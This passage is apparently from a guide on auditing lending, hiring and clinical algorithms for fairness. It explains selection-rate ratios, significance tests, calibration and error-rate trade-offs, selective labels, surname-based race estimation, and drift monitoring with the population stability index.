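To estimate how noisy the scores were across all applicants, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky borrowers were who only just qualified. They used the timing of inspections under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in their local communities. Banks approve more loans just before an inspection, so the default rate on those extra loans shows how risky these borrowers are. The rate was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. Lenders therefore did not seem to be requiring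 minority borrowers to be much safer than others, as they would if they were simply prejudiced against them.

The noise in minority applicants' credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that of the noise in other applicants' scores. When Blattner and Nelson simulated equally precise scores for both groups, the minority approval rate rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half the approval gap. Nearly half of the increase came from lenders no longer rejecting people whose true risk was acceptable. Basing decisions on credit scores alone, without information such as debt relative to income, widened the gap in mistaken rejections.

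The 8-point gain comes from a simulation that held the rest of the market constant and used refinancing loans to estimate marginal default. The simulation also assumed that better data would become available, with no account of how. People usually build up a credit file by borrowing and repaying, so a rejection today can leave them with a thin file the next time they apply.

Lenders may try to protect these applicants by sending uncertain cases to a person. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that this can create another inequality, because groups with incomplete credit histories are likely to be classed as uncertain more often. They would then face more delays, extra checks or refusals to decide. Earnest's alleged practices also show that a human reviewer without clear rules may add inconsistency.

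### Mortgage prices with and without a loan officer

Removing the loan officer does not reliably remove price gaps. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies behind many US mortgages, set their own prices for credit risk, so researchers can compare borrowers whose loans carry the same risk for the lender. The working paper *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) estimated that Latino and Black borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest on loans to buy a home and 0.036 points more on refinancing. The first figure is about $158 a year on a $200,000 mortgage. Across all such borrowers, the extra interest came to $765 million a year.

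The published version, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), gives a lower total of over $450 million a year. It also compares financial technology lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms, with other lenders. The two groups had similar price gaps on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. For loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, the technology lenders had smaller gaps on mortgages from 2009 to 2015 and on refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

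An algorithm can set different interest rates for equally risky borrowers because the rate includes the lender's profit margin as well as the risk of default. It could set a higher margin for borrowers who have fewer alternatives or are less likely to shop around. The price gaps were particularly large in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, which fits that explanation but does not prove it. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the default predictions would miss a gap created by the margin.

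### The Apple Card investigation

In 2019 customers complained on social media that Goldman Sachs, the issuer of the Apple Card, discriminated against women by offering them lower credit limits and unfairly refusing them accounts. The New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021 it reported no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact, according to *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

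FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* describes the investigators' finding that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. This is good evidence that the bank did not treat women worse than men with the same credit records, but weaker evidence about whether the records themselves put women at a disadvantage. If a couple's older accounts are all in the husband's name, for example, the wife may have a thinner credit file even though they share their money. Comparing her only with men who also have thin files would not reveal that disadvantage.

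The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, which it said had undermined trust in the credit decisions. Banking Dive reports that the companies also changed a policy that had made approved applicants wait six months before appealing their credit terms.

### Language models as underwriters

A lender could also ask a general language model to judge applications. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit found no significant racial gaps in lending or hiring, but the models did not set interest rates. Gerszberg and colleagues found pay gaps in models that favoured hiring women, so equal approval rates would be poor evidence that loans are priced equally.

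An audit that changes only the applicant's name can detect whether a language model's output depends on the name. Because the credit history stays the same, the audit cannot measure how the model treats groups whose real credit files contain less information.

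## Measuring outcomes across groups

Real applicants differ in much more than their names, so an auditor has to compare their actual results across groups to find out how a tool affects them. Auditors can use several measures, and the same tool can look fair on one and unfair on another.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Most comparisons start with the *adverse impact ratio* (AIR), which is one group's selection rate divided by the comparison group's. If a hiring tool selects 400 of 800 applicants from Group A and 70 of 200 from Group B, the rates are 50% and 35%, and Group B's AIR is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70.

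In the US, people usually compare this figure with 0.80, the threshold in the *four-fifths rule*, which comes from guidelines on hiring tests that several federal agencies issued together in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count as adverse impact if it is large enough to matter and unlikely to be chance, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. Agencies may disregard a larger gap when the numbers are small or a special recruitment drive made the applicant pool unusual.

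The word "rule" has led many developers to mistake the four-fifths rule for a legal standard. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for setting enforcement priorities. Courts have generally refused to treat it as the legal test, so a plaintiff can win with a selection-rate ratio above 0.80 and lose with one below it. Vendors still cite the rule as a measure of legal compliance.

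The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The National Law Review gives projected dates of November 2026 for the final action and January 2027 for it to take effect, but the EEOC had issued no final rule when that article appeared. The ratio will still be useful for describing a gap, whatever happens to the 0.80 threshold.

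The adverse impact ratio (AIR) exaggerates gaps when few people succeed and understates them when most do. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of White applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has an AIR of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule, although the gap is half a percentage point. The second has an AIR of 0.81 and passes, although it rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as White applicants.

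### Whether a gap could be chance

The AIR also takes no account of how many people applied. The usual check is the two-proportion *z*-test, which divides the gap in selection rates by the amount that chance would typically produce:

*z* = (*p*A − *p*B) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)]

Here *p*A and *p*B are the two selection rates, *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the overall selection rate. If the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate, *z* would be above 2 or below −2 only about one time in 20. Auditors usually call a gap that large *statistically significant*.

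| Group A selected | Group B selected | AIR | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 800 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| 40 of 80 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| 20,000 of 40,000 (50%) | 4,800 of 10,000 (48%) | 0.96 | 3.6 |

The first two employers have the same AIR, but the evidence against the second is much weaker. Chance would produce a gap that large about 23% of the time, and if one more person from Group B had got through, the second employer's AIR would have been exactly 0.80. Its tool may still be just as biased as the first employer's, but it had too few applicants to prove it. For numbers this small, auditors often use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly rather than using an approximation that works best for large samples.

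The gap at the third employer is almost certainly real, but it is only two percentage points. With enough data, nearly any difference becomes statistically significant, so auditors also ask about *practical significance*, meaning whether the gap is large enough to matter. They can't decide this from statistics alone. Equal selection rates would have meant 200 more successful applicants from Group B, which is a small share of 10,000 people but still a lot of jobs. Relman Colfax, Upstart's monitor, notes that courts disagree on whether a plaintiff has to show practical significance.

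### Gaps in scores and prices

Scores and interest rates are not yes-or-no decisions, so they have no selection rate. Auditors compare them with the *standardised mean difference* (SMD):

SMD = (average for the protected group − average for the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation across everyone

The standard deviation measures how spread out the values are. In the earlier example of the lender with two interest rates, the averages were 18% for Group A and 22.5% for Group B. The standard deviation is about 7.2 points, so the standardized mean difference (SMD) is 4.5 ÷ 7.2, or about 0.63. Relman Colfax treated an SMD above 0.30 as practically significant in its tests of Upstart, and reports that many lenders do the same. The firm used a *t*-test, which works much like the *z*-test for selection rates, to check that a difference in averages was not due to chance.

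Dividing the difference between groups by the standard deviation makes results on different scales comparable, but it can make a costly difference look small. If mortgage rates had a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the extra 0.079 points that Bartlett and colleagues first estimated for Latino and Black home buyers would be a standardized mean difference (SMD) of only 0.16, even though the extra interest adds up to a large sum across all borrowers.

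A small SMD in scores can also produce a large gap in decisions. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and Group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower, the AIR depends on the cut-off.

| Group A selected | Group B selected | AIR |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 6.3% | 0.63 |

Upstart's results fit this pattern. For Black applicants, the SMDs for predicted default risk and price were both below 0.30, but the AIR for approvals was below the monitor's stricter threshold of 0.90. The monitor, Relman Colfax, calculated approvals using the limits of the bank with the highest maximum interest rate. A bank with a lower maximum would have approved fewer people, and the table suggests that its AIR could have been worse.

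An employer could make a tool look fair by choosing a cut-off score at which the groups' selection rates happen to be close. Raghavan and Kim warn that the ranking might still favour one group, which will matter if managers later use it to decide whom to interview. Some employers have no cut-off and offer the job to each candidate down the list until somebody accepts. A selection rate calculated at an arbitrary score would then poorly describe how they hire.

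### Calibration and error rates

All the measures so far can be calculated without knowing whether any of the decisions were correct. An auditor who knows what happened to people afterwards can also check whether the tool's predictions were equally good for each group.

*Calibration* means that predicted risk agrees with observed frequency, so that of the people given a 10% risk, about 10% have the outcome. An auditor checks this separately for each group. Calibration concerns the score, whereas the other common measures concern the decision at a particular cut-off:

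- The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags anyway. For a lender predicting default, these are applicants it refuses who would have repaid.
- The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses. *Sensitivity* is the share it catches, so the two add up to 100%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome.

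A calibrated score can still have different precision in two groups. If everyone above the cut-off has a 90% risk in Group A and a 60% risk in Group B, precision is 90% for Group A and 60% for Group B, even though every score matches the actual risk.

These measures became the subject of a public argument in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high risk. Defenders of the tool replied, also correctly, that its scores were calibrated and that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both races.

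### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings about COMPAS had to occur together. A hypothetical hospital tool that flags patients it predicts will become seriously ill can illustrate why. Half of Group A and 30% of Group B will become ill. In both groups, the tool catches 80% of those patients, and 80% of its flags are correct.

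| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will become ill | 500 | 300 |
| Ill and flagged (80% of the ill) | 400 | 240 |
| All flagged, if 80% of flags are correct | 500 | 300 |
| Well but flagged | 100 | 60 |
| Will stay well | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

Nobody chose the figures in the last row. Once the outcome rate, the precision and the sensitivity are fixed, there is only one possible false positive rate. Chouldechova gives the general formula:

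false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × sensitivity

where *p* is the group's outcome rate. For Group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for Group B it is 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.086. The hospital could raise Group B's false positive rate to 20% while still catching 80% of the ill, but it would then flag 140 healthy patients alongside 240 ill ones. A flag would be right 80% of the time in Group A and only 63% of the time in Group B. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants had reoffended, so some imbalance was unavoidable at any cut-off with equal precision.

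*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a cut-off. The result concerns three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't have it. All three can hold only if the groups have equal outcome rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

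A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people who have the outcome and *y* the average score of people who don't. In a calibrated tool, a group's average score equals its outcome rate *p*, so

*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*

If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means everyone who has the outcome scores 100% and everyone else scores zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' outcome rates are nearly equal. The result applies to any way of assigning risk scores, including human judgement.

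### Which measure suits which decision

A tool usually can't satisfy every measure, so someone has to decide which mistakes matter most. That decision is another value choice built into the tool, and people disagree about it for good reasons.

Equal selection rates make most sense when the aim is to distribute opportunities. Chouldechova considers them well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for accepting the same proportion of each group, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. They also work poorly in medicine if one group is sicker, because treating all groups at the same rate would leave more of that group's ill patients without care.

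Calibration matters most when people read the score as a probability, or when a lender uses it to set a price. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, a decision-maker has a reason to treat those groups differently. But calibration alone guarantees little. The flexible model in an earlier lending example was perfectly calibrated, yet it rejected everyone in Group B, including every good borrower, while rejecting no good borrowers in Group A.

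The main argument for comparing error rates is that borrowers who would have repaid have done nothing to deserve a worse chance of approval than good borrowers in another group. The main argument against is that error rates depend on how many people in each group are near the cut-off, as well as on how the tool treats them. A lender could equalise the rates by using a separate cut-off for each group, but it would then accept one applicant and refuse another with the same risk because of their groups, which is disparate treatment.

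In medicine, the harm from each kind of mistake often determines which measure to compare across groups. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, recommend comparing the share of missed cases when a score decides who gets extra support after leaving hospital, because a missed patient may die of an unnoticed complication, while a false alarm mostly wastes a nurse's time. They choose the same measure for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because each hour of delay in treating septic shock lowers survival by about 7.6%. They add that the sepsis comparison should use a fixed alarm rate, since a tool could otherwise avoid missing any cases by flagging every patient. False alarms are more serious for a tool that predicts death in hospital, because they could lead doctors to discuss limiting treatment with a family too early.

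For loan approvals, the wrongful refusal rate deserves more attention than it usually gets, but it is also the hardest figure to obtain.

### Outcomes that nobody records

A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and an employer never sees rejected applicants do the job. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that selection rates avoid this problem because they don't depend on outcomes. Calibration and error rates do depend on outcomes, so an auditor who calculates them only for accepted people can miss nearly all of a disparity between groups.

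Here is an invented lender whose two groups are equally good at repaying.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 720 | 450 |
| Approved, defaulted | 80 | 50 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 80 | 350 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 120 | 150 |
| Repayment rate among the approved | 90% | 90% |
| Share of all good borrowers refused | 10% | 44% |

The lender's repayment records cover only the first two rows, where the groups look identical. An auditor would notice the approval rates of 80% and 50%, but the lender could reply that Group B's refused applicants were riskier. The records would not show that those applicants were in fact safer.

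This problem also affects tests of new models. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved borrowers systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair lending models were for all applicants. Retraining won't necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a model that accepts only one type of person, and everyone it accepts succeeds. Each new round of data then matches the model's predictions, however wrong the model is about everyone else, so it can end up arbitrarily far from the correct model.

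The missing labels do not always hurt the group that suffered discrimination. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes a hiring manager who is biased against Black applicants and accepts only those who seem exceptionally promising, partly for reasons that the data do not record. Those hired outperform White colleagues with the same recorded qualifications, so a tool trained on job performance learns to favour Black applicants. A résumé filter trained on the manager's decisions would copy the bias instead.

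The *outcome test* is a traditional way to look for discrimination using data only on accepted people. If a lender's minority borrowers repay more often than its other borrowers, the lender has probably held minority applicants to a higher standard. However, *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) found in simulations that this test is often wrong and can even misidentify which group faces discrimination.

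The outcome test, which compares how often each group's approved applicants repay, can misidentify which group faced the stricter standard. Suppose half of Group A's applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and half have an 82% chance, while Group B's are split evenly between 85% and 82%. The lender requires at least an 80% chance from Group A and 84% from Group B. It approves all of Group A, who repay 88.5% of the time, and only the better half of Group B, who repay 85% of the time. The test would therefore suggest that the lender was more lenient with Group B, even though it refused Group B's 82% applicants and lent to Group A's. The test fails here because it compares averages across all approved applicants, while discrimination affects applicants near the cut-off.

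### Learning about the people who were refused

The most direct remedy is to accept a few refused applicants at random. If the lender in the table approved 50 of Group B's 500 refused applicants by lottery, about 35 would repay. Multiplying by ten gives the correct figure of 350 wrongful refusals, but a sample that small could easily give an estimate anywhere from about 290 to 410. At $1,000 earned on each repaid loan and $9,000 lost on each default, the lender would lose a net $100,000 or so on the 50 loans, and some borrowers would end up with a default on their credit record. A hospital could give extra care to randomly chosen patients, but it could not ethically withhold treatment that a patient clearly needs to see what happens.

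Another approach compares strict and lenient human reviewers. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned applicants. The strict one approves 500, of whom 25 default. The lenient one approves 700, of whom 75 default. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, the extra 200 borrowers account for the extra 50 defaults, so three-quarters of the people whom only the strict officer would refuse repay their loans. Blattner and Nelson used the same reasoning when they studied the extra loans that banks make before an inspection. The method fails if managers give the difficult cases to one officer, and it provides no information about applicants whom even the lenient officer refuses.

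If neither approach is possible, an auditor can calculate *bounds* from the best and worst cases. In the table, the lender knows that 450 approved borrowers in Group B repaid and that it refused 500 people. If none of those 500 would have repaid, it wrongly refused 0% of good borrowers. If all of them would have, it wrongly refused 500 out of 950, or 53%. For Group A, the range is 0% to 22%. The true rates, 44% for Group B and 10% for Group A, are within these ranges, but the ranges overlap, so the auditor cannot tell which group had the higher rate of wrongful refusals.

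Stronger assumptions give more precise answers. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that an auditor can calculate exact figures by assuming that labels are *missing at random*, meaning that refused applicants would have done as well as accepted applicants with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption may be reasonable if a tool made every decision from recorded data alone, but it is much less plausible if loan officers met the applicants and acted on what they noticed.

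Liu and colleagues also found that bounds are sometimes enough to prove that another model would be more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes were. This result applies when accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by selection rates.

Some researchers fill in the missing outcomes with predictions or expert opinion. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients, whose treatment determines whether it is known if they would have recovered. It uses ordinary accuracy tests for patients whose outcomes are certain and experts' guesses for the others. Using these guesses is better than leaving the patients out, but any prejudice the experts have would become part of the test.

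### Estimating race from surname and address

An auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group. US lenders usually have no record of race for loans other than mortgages, so they estimate it. In its tests of Upstart, Relman Colfax used *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, which combines two kinds of information. For each racial or ethnic group, the method multiplies

share of people with the surname who belong to the group × share of the group's population who live in the area

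and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

For example, 60% of people with an applicant's surname might be White and 40% Black, and the applicant's neighbourhood might be home to one in every 10,000 White Americans and three in every 10,000 Black Americans. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood rate per 10,000 gives 0.6 for White and 1.2 for Black, so the applicant has a one-third chance of being White and a two-thirds chance of being Black. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people with different surnames are equally likely to live in the area.

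The auditor can then use the probabilities as weights, as Relman Colfax did. This applicant would add two-thirds to the count of Black applicants and one-third to the count of White applicants. Alternatively, the auditor can assign people to a group only when the probability is above a cut-off such as 80%, and leave out everyone else, including this applicant. The firm inferred sex from first names, using an 80% cut-off. Age was simpler because applicants give their date of birth.

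Weighting applicants by their estimated probability of belonging to each group can hide a gap in approval rates. For example, a lender might have 100 Black and 100 White applicants, each estimated to have a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being White. If the lender approves 30 of the Black applicants and 60 of the White applicants, the weighted method assigns half of the 90 approvals to each group, so both appear to have an approval rate of 45%. The method works better for people whose group is nearly certain, so the measured gap across all applicants will usually shrink but not disappear.

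A cut-off avoids this dilution but changes which applicants the auditor studies. The Black applicants who remain will mostly live in heavily Black neighbourhoods or have distinctive surnames. If they also have thinner credit files than other Black applicants, the measured gap will be too large. With either method, an ordinary significance test does not account for uncertainty about who belongs to each group, so it makes the result look more certain than it is.

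The estimates are too poor to use for some groups. Relman Colfax therefore did not test for disparate impact on American Indian and Alaska Native or multiracial applicants, so its reports do not show whether Upstart's model disadvantaged them.

### Intersecting groups and small samples

Checking race and sex separately can miss people who are disadvantaged by a combination of the two. For example, an employer with 100 applicants in each of four groups might select 60 White women, 40 White men, 40 Black women and 60 Black men. Its selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but it selects Black women only two-thirds as often as White women (*z* = 2.8).

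Roy, Girmachew and Chavan cite 2021 research on chest X-ray models that looked very accurate overall but missed disease most often in patients who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group.

Each extra division of a group leaves fewer people to study. A hospital with 10,000 patients might have 1,000 who are Black, 500 who are Black women and 100 who are Black women over 65. If 10% of those 100 are ill, the hospital has ten cases from which to estimate how often its tool misses illness in this group. If the tool misses two, the estimated miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

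Before comparing groups, it helps to work out the smallest gap the data could reliably reveal. When about half of all applicants succeed, a test with 100 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, it has the same chance of detecting a 6-point gap, and with 10,000, a gap of about 2 points. An audit of 100 people per group that finds no significant gap has not ruled out a 10-point gap. In synthetic data covering 15 characteristics such as income and housing, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan found that the number of significant results depended more on the gap's size relative to the smallest detectable gap than on its raw size.

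Ferrara criticises audits that apply the same fixed threshold to every group, because they raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. He proposes standard tests for large groups and Bayesian methods for small ones, with a "no-power zone" where there is too little data to detect unfairness.

Testing more groups produces more false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level is 64%, and repeating the tests every month raises it further. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison, which makes real gaps in small groups even harder to detect. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing the most important group combinations to test before looking at the data, and by collecting several years of records for the smallest groups.

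## Detecting drift after launch

A tool can pass every test before launch and get worse afterwards without anyone editing it. *Drift* is a change after launch in the people the tool scores, in their outcomes, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If drift affects some groups more than others, it can open a gap between them that the original tests did not find. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this fairness drift.

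### What can change

The mix of people a tool is used on sometimes changes after launch. Women had 7.6% of the operations in US Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2013 and 11.5% in 2023, according to *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025). A model trained on the 2013 records would have learned from few women, and the hospitals would now be using it on more women.

The outcome a tool predicts can also become more or less common. In a recession, more borrowers default at every level of credit score. A lender's predicted default rates are then too low, even if the data on its applicants look the same as the year before.

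In other cases, the relationship between an input and the outcome changes. A hiring tool may have learned that a well-written cover letter predicts careful work. Once most applicants write their letters with a language model, the quality of the letter predicts this poorly.

Finally, a data feed or a supplier's model can change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a scorecard that treats anyone with more than two credit enquiries in two months as high risk. When a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit for its advertising, every potential customer has an extra enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* points out that even new laboratory hardware can make predictions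 fail in hospitals. Suppliers also replace their language models, so an employer that screens résumés with one needs a record of which version scored each applicant.

### The population stability index

Banks usually look for drift with the *population stability index* (PSI), which compares the current spread of a score or an input with its spread when the model was built. The analyst divides the range into bins and calculates

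PSI = sum over all bins of (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share ÷ baseline share)

Here is a score whose five bins, ordered from safest to riskiest, each held 20% of applicants at the start.

| Bin | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 5 (riskiest) | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
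| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a bin adds to the total whether it grows or shrinks.

Most banks would investigate a PSI of 0.135. But if the only applicants who shift this way are a group making up 10% of the total, the overall shares become 19%, 19.5%, 20%, 20.5% and 21%. The overall PSI is then about 0.001, too low to prompt an investigation. For small changes, the index grows roughly with the square of the shift, so diluting the shift tenfold shrinks the index about a hundredfold.

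If the lender approves the three safest bins, the group's approval rate falls from 60% to 45% while everyone else's stays at 60%. Its adverse impact ratio drops from 1 to 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. To catch this, an analyst has to calculate the index for each group separately.

### Where the cut-offs come from

The usual PSI cut-offs come from an example in a 1994 book by Lewis, in which a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher may mean rebuilding the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, traced the cut-offs to this example and found no link to any defined size of shift or to sample size. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, also criticised analysts for using them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.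 Some sources use different cut-offs. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2 instead of 0.25.

Sample size matters because chance alone makes the index positive. If the population has not changed, the average PSI is approximately

(number of bins − 1) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

where *n* and *m* are the numbers of people in the two samples. With ten bins and 200 people in each sample, that is 0.09, almost enough to trigger an investigation. With 10,000 in each, it is 0.0018.

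Potgieter and colleagues simulated how this affects decisions. With ten bins and 50 current borrowers, the index exceeded the 0.25 cut-off 24% of the time even though the population had not changed. With 500 borrowers and a moderate real shift, the index almost never reached 0.25. The second result is less serious than the first because the true index in that simulation was 0.1, the level at which Lewis recommends investigating rather than rebuilding.

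An ordinary significance test would not solve this, because it flags trivial changes in large samples, just as it does with selection rates. With 100,000 people in each sample, du Pisanie and colleagues found that even a move from 50% to 50.5% male customers was statistically significant. In small samples, a test can miss real shifts. In *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026) ran simulations in which a test based on the PSI detected a real shift only 32% of the time with 200 cases in each sample. They recommend at least 400, but many protected groups will not have that many cases in a month or even a year.

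Small groups also leave some bins nearly empty. In a group of 1,000, a bin that falls from 50 people to one adds 0.19 to the index by itself, and an empty bin makes it infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests that Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure with an upper limit, is more stable in these cases but less sensitive to real shifts.

Potgieter and colleagues propose first choosing a tolerable shift, such as five percentage points in any bin, and then testing whether the population has shifted by more than that. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but the choice is visible, so others can dispute it.

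The index's main limitation is that it doesn't measure outcomes, and no cut-off can fix that. In the recession example, the applicants' scores might not change, so the PSI could stay near zero while defaults rose. In the example of the new lender's credit checks, the PSI would jump even though nobody had become riskier.

### Waiting for outcomes

The direct way to find drift is to compare predictions with what later happened. For each new batch of people, an auditor can recalculate calibration and error rates and check how well the score still ranks those who have the outcome above those who don't. Statisticians call this ranking ability *discrimination*, a meaning unrelated to unfair treatment. They usually measure it with the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it.

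An auditor who tracks only the AUC can miss seriously inaccurate predictions. If everyone's risk of default doubled, the riskiest borrowers would still rank highest and the AUC would hardly move, but every prediction would be half what it should be.

These checks also come late. Lenders often define default as missing three payments within 12 months, so a bank cannot fully assess January's loans until the following January. If a data feed broke in January, the bank would have made a year of faulty decisions by then. An employer may wait just as long for a new hire's first performance review, and it gets no reviews for the applicants it rejected.

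Chance also makes drift hard to detect in small groups. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank that expects five defaults among 100 borrowers because their average predicted risk is 5%. Even if the prediction is right, nine or more will default about 6% of the time. A bank that lends to only 100 people a year from a protected group would therefore struggle to notice that their default rate had nearly doubled. Checking more often does not add borrowers, and it creates more chances for a false alarm unless the bank uses a method designed for repeated checks, such as CUSUM.

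### Drift at Veterans Affairs

The best-documented recent case is the Care Assessment Needs score, which the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million patients. It predicts whether a patient will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied the version trained on 2016 records and introduced in January 2019. They recalculated every patient's score each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked the outcomes the following March.

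| Patients scored in | December 2016 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital or died within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Share of flagged patients who had the outcome (precision) | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Share of other patients flagged anyway (false positive rate) | 8.5% | 8.8% |

The flagged patients are those with scores in the top 10%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the higher false positive rate meant 18,288 more false alarms in the final year.

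Most of this seems to come from the outcome becoming rarer rather than the score getting worse at ranking patients. The AUC stayed stable, and in both years the score flagged about 48% of the patients who went on to have the outcome. The health service always flags the top 10%, however many people are ill, so when the outcome became about a fifth less common, precision fell by about the same proportion. However, calibration got worse among patients with the highest predicted risks, where the score matters most to doctors.

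Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how often people visited clinics, had blood tests and went to hospital, but this appears to be only part of the explanation. In their yearly figures, precision fell from 18.4% for patients scored in December 2018 to 15.7% for those scored a year later, more than half of the total fall. The second group's outcomes ran only to March 2020, so the pandemic had little time to affect them.

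The health service judges its own care partly by the share of high-risk patients who receive a palliative care visit, and the drift made this measure misleading. The share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among the high-risk patients who had a visit, the proportion who survived 90 days without being admitted rose from 61% to 69%. A manager watching only the share would have missed this change in which patients were getting visits.

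Davis and colleagues studied whether drift affects groups differently. They used 2013 records from the same health service to train models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation, then tracked them over 1.57 million later cases up to 2023. These were research models based on a widely used surgical risk calculator, not the tools doctors were using.

The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but it declined faster for Black patients. The gap in accuracy between men and women widened in all three models. The pneumonia model's calibration gap between men and women narrowed over time, however, because calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. Since a gap can narrow because a model got worse for one group, an auditor needs each group's own figures as well as the difference between them. Updating the models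 on data from all patients together closed some gaps and widened others.

### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

Lenders, hospitals and employers can learn something before the final outcome is known. A missed first payment is an early sign of trouble for a lender, and a resignation during probation is one for an employer. Both are substitute targets, so they can mislead. Someone with irregular wages may miss the first payment and still repay in full. If one group has more such people, its loans will look worse early on than they turn out to be.

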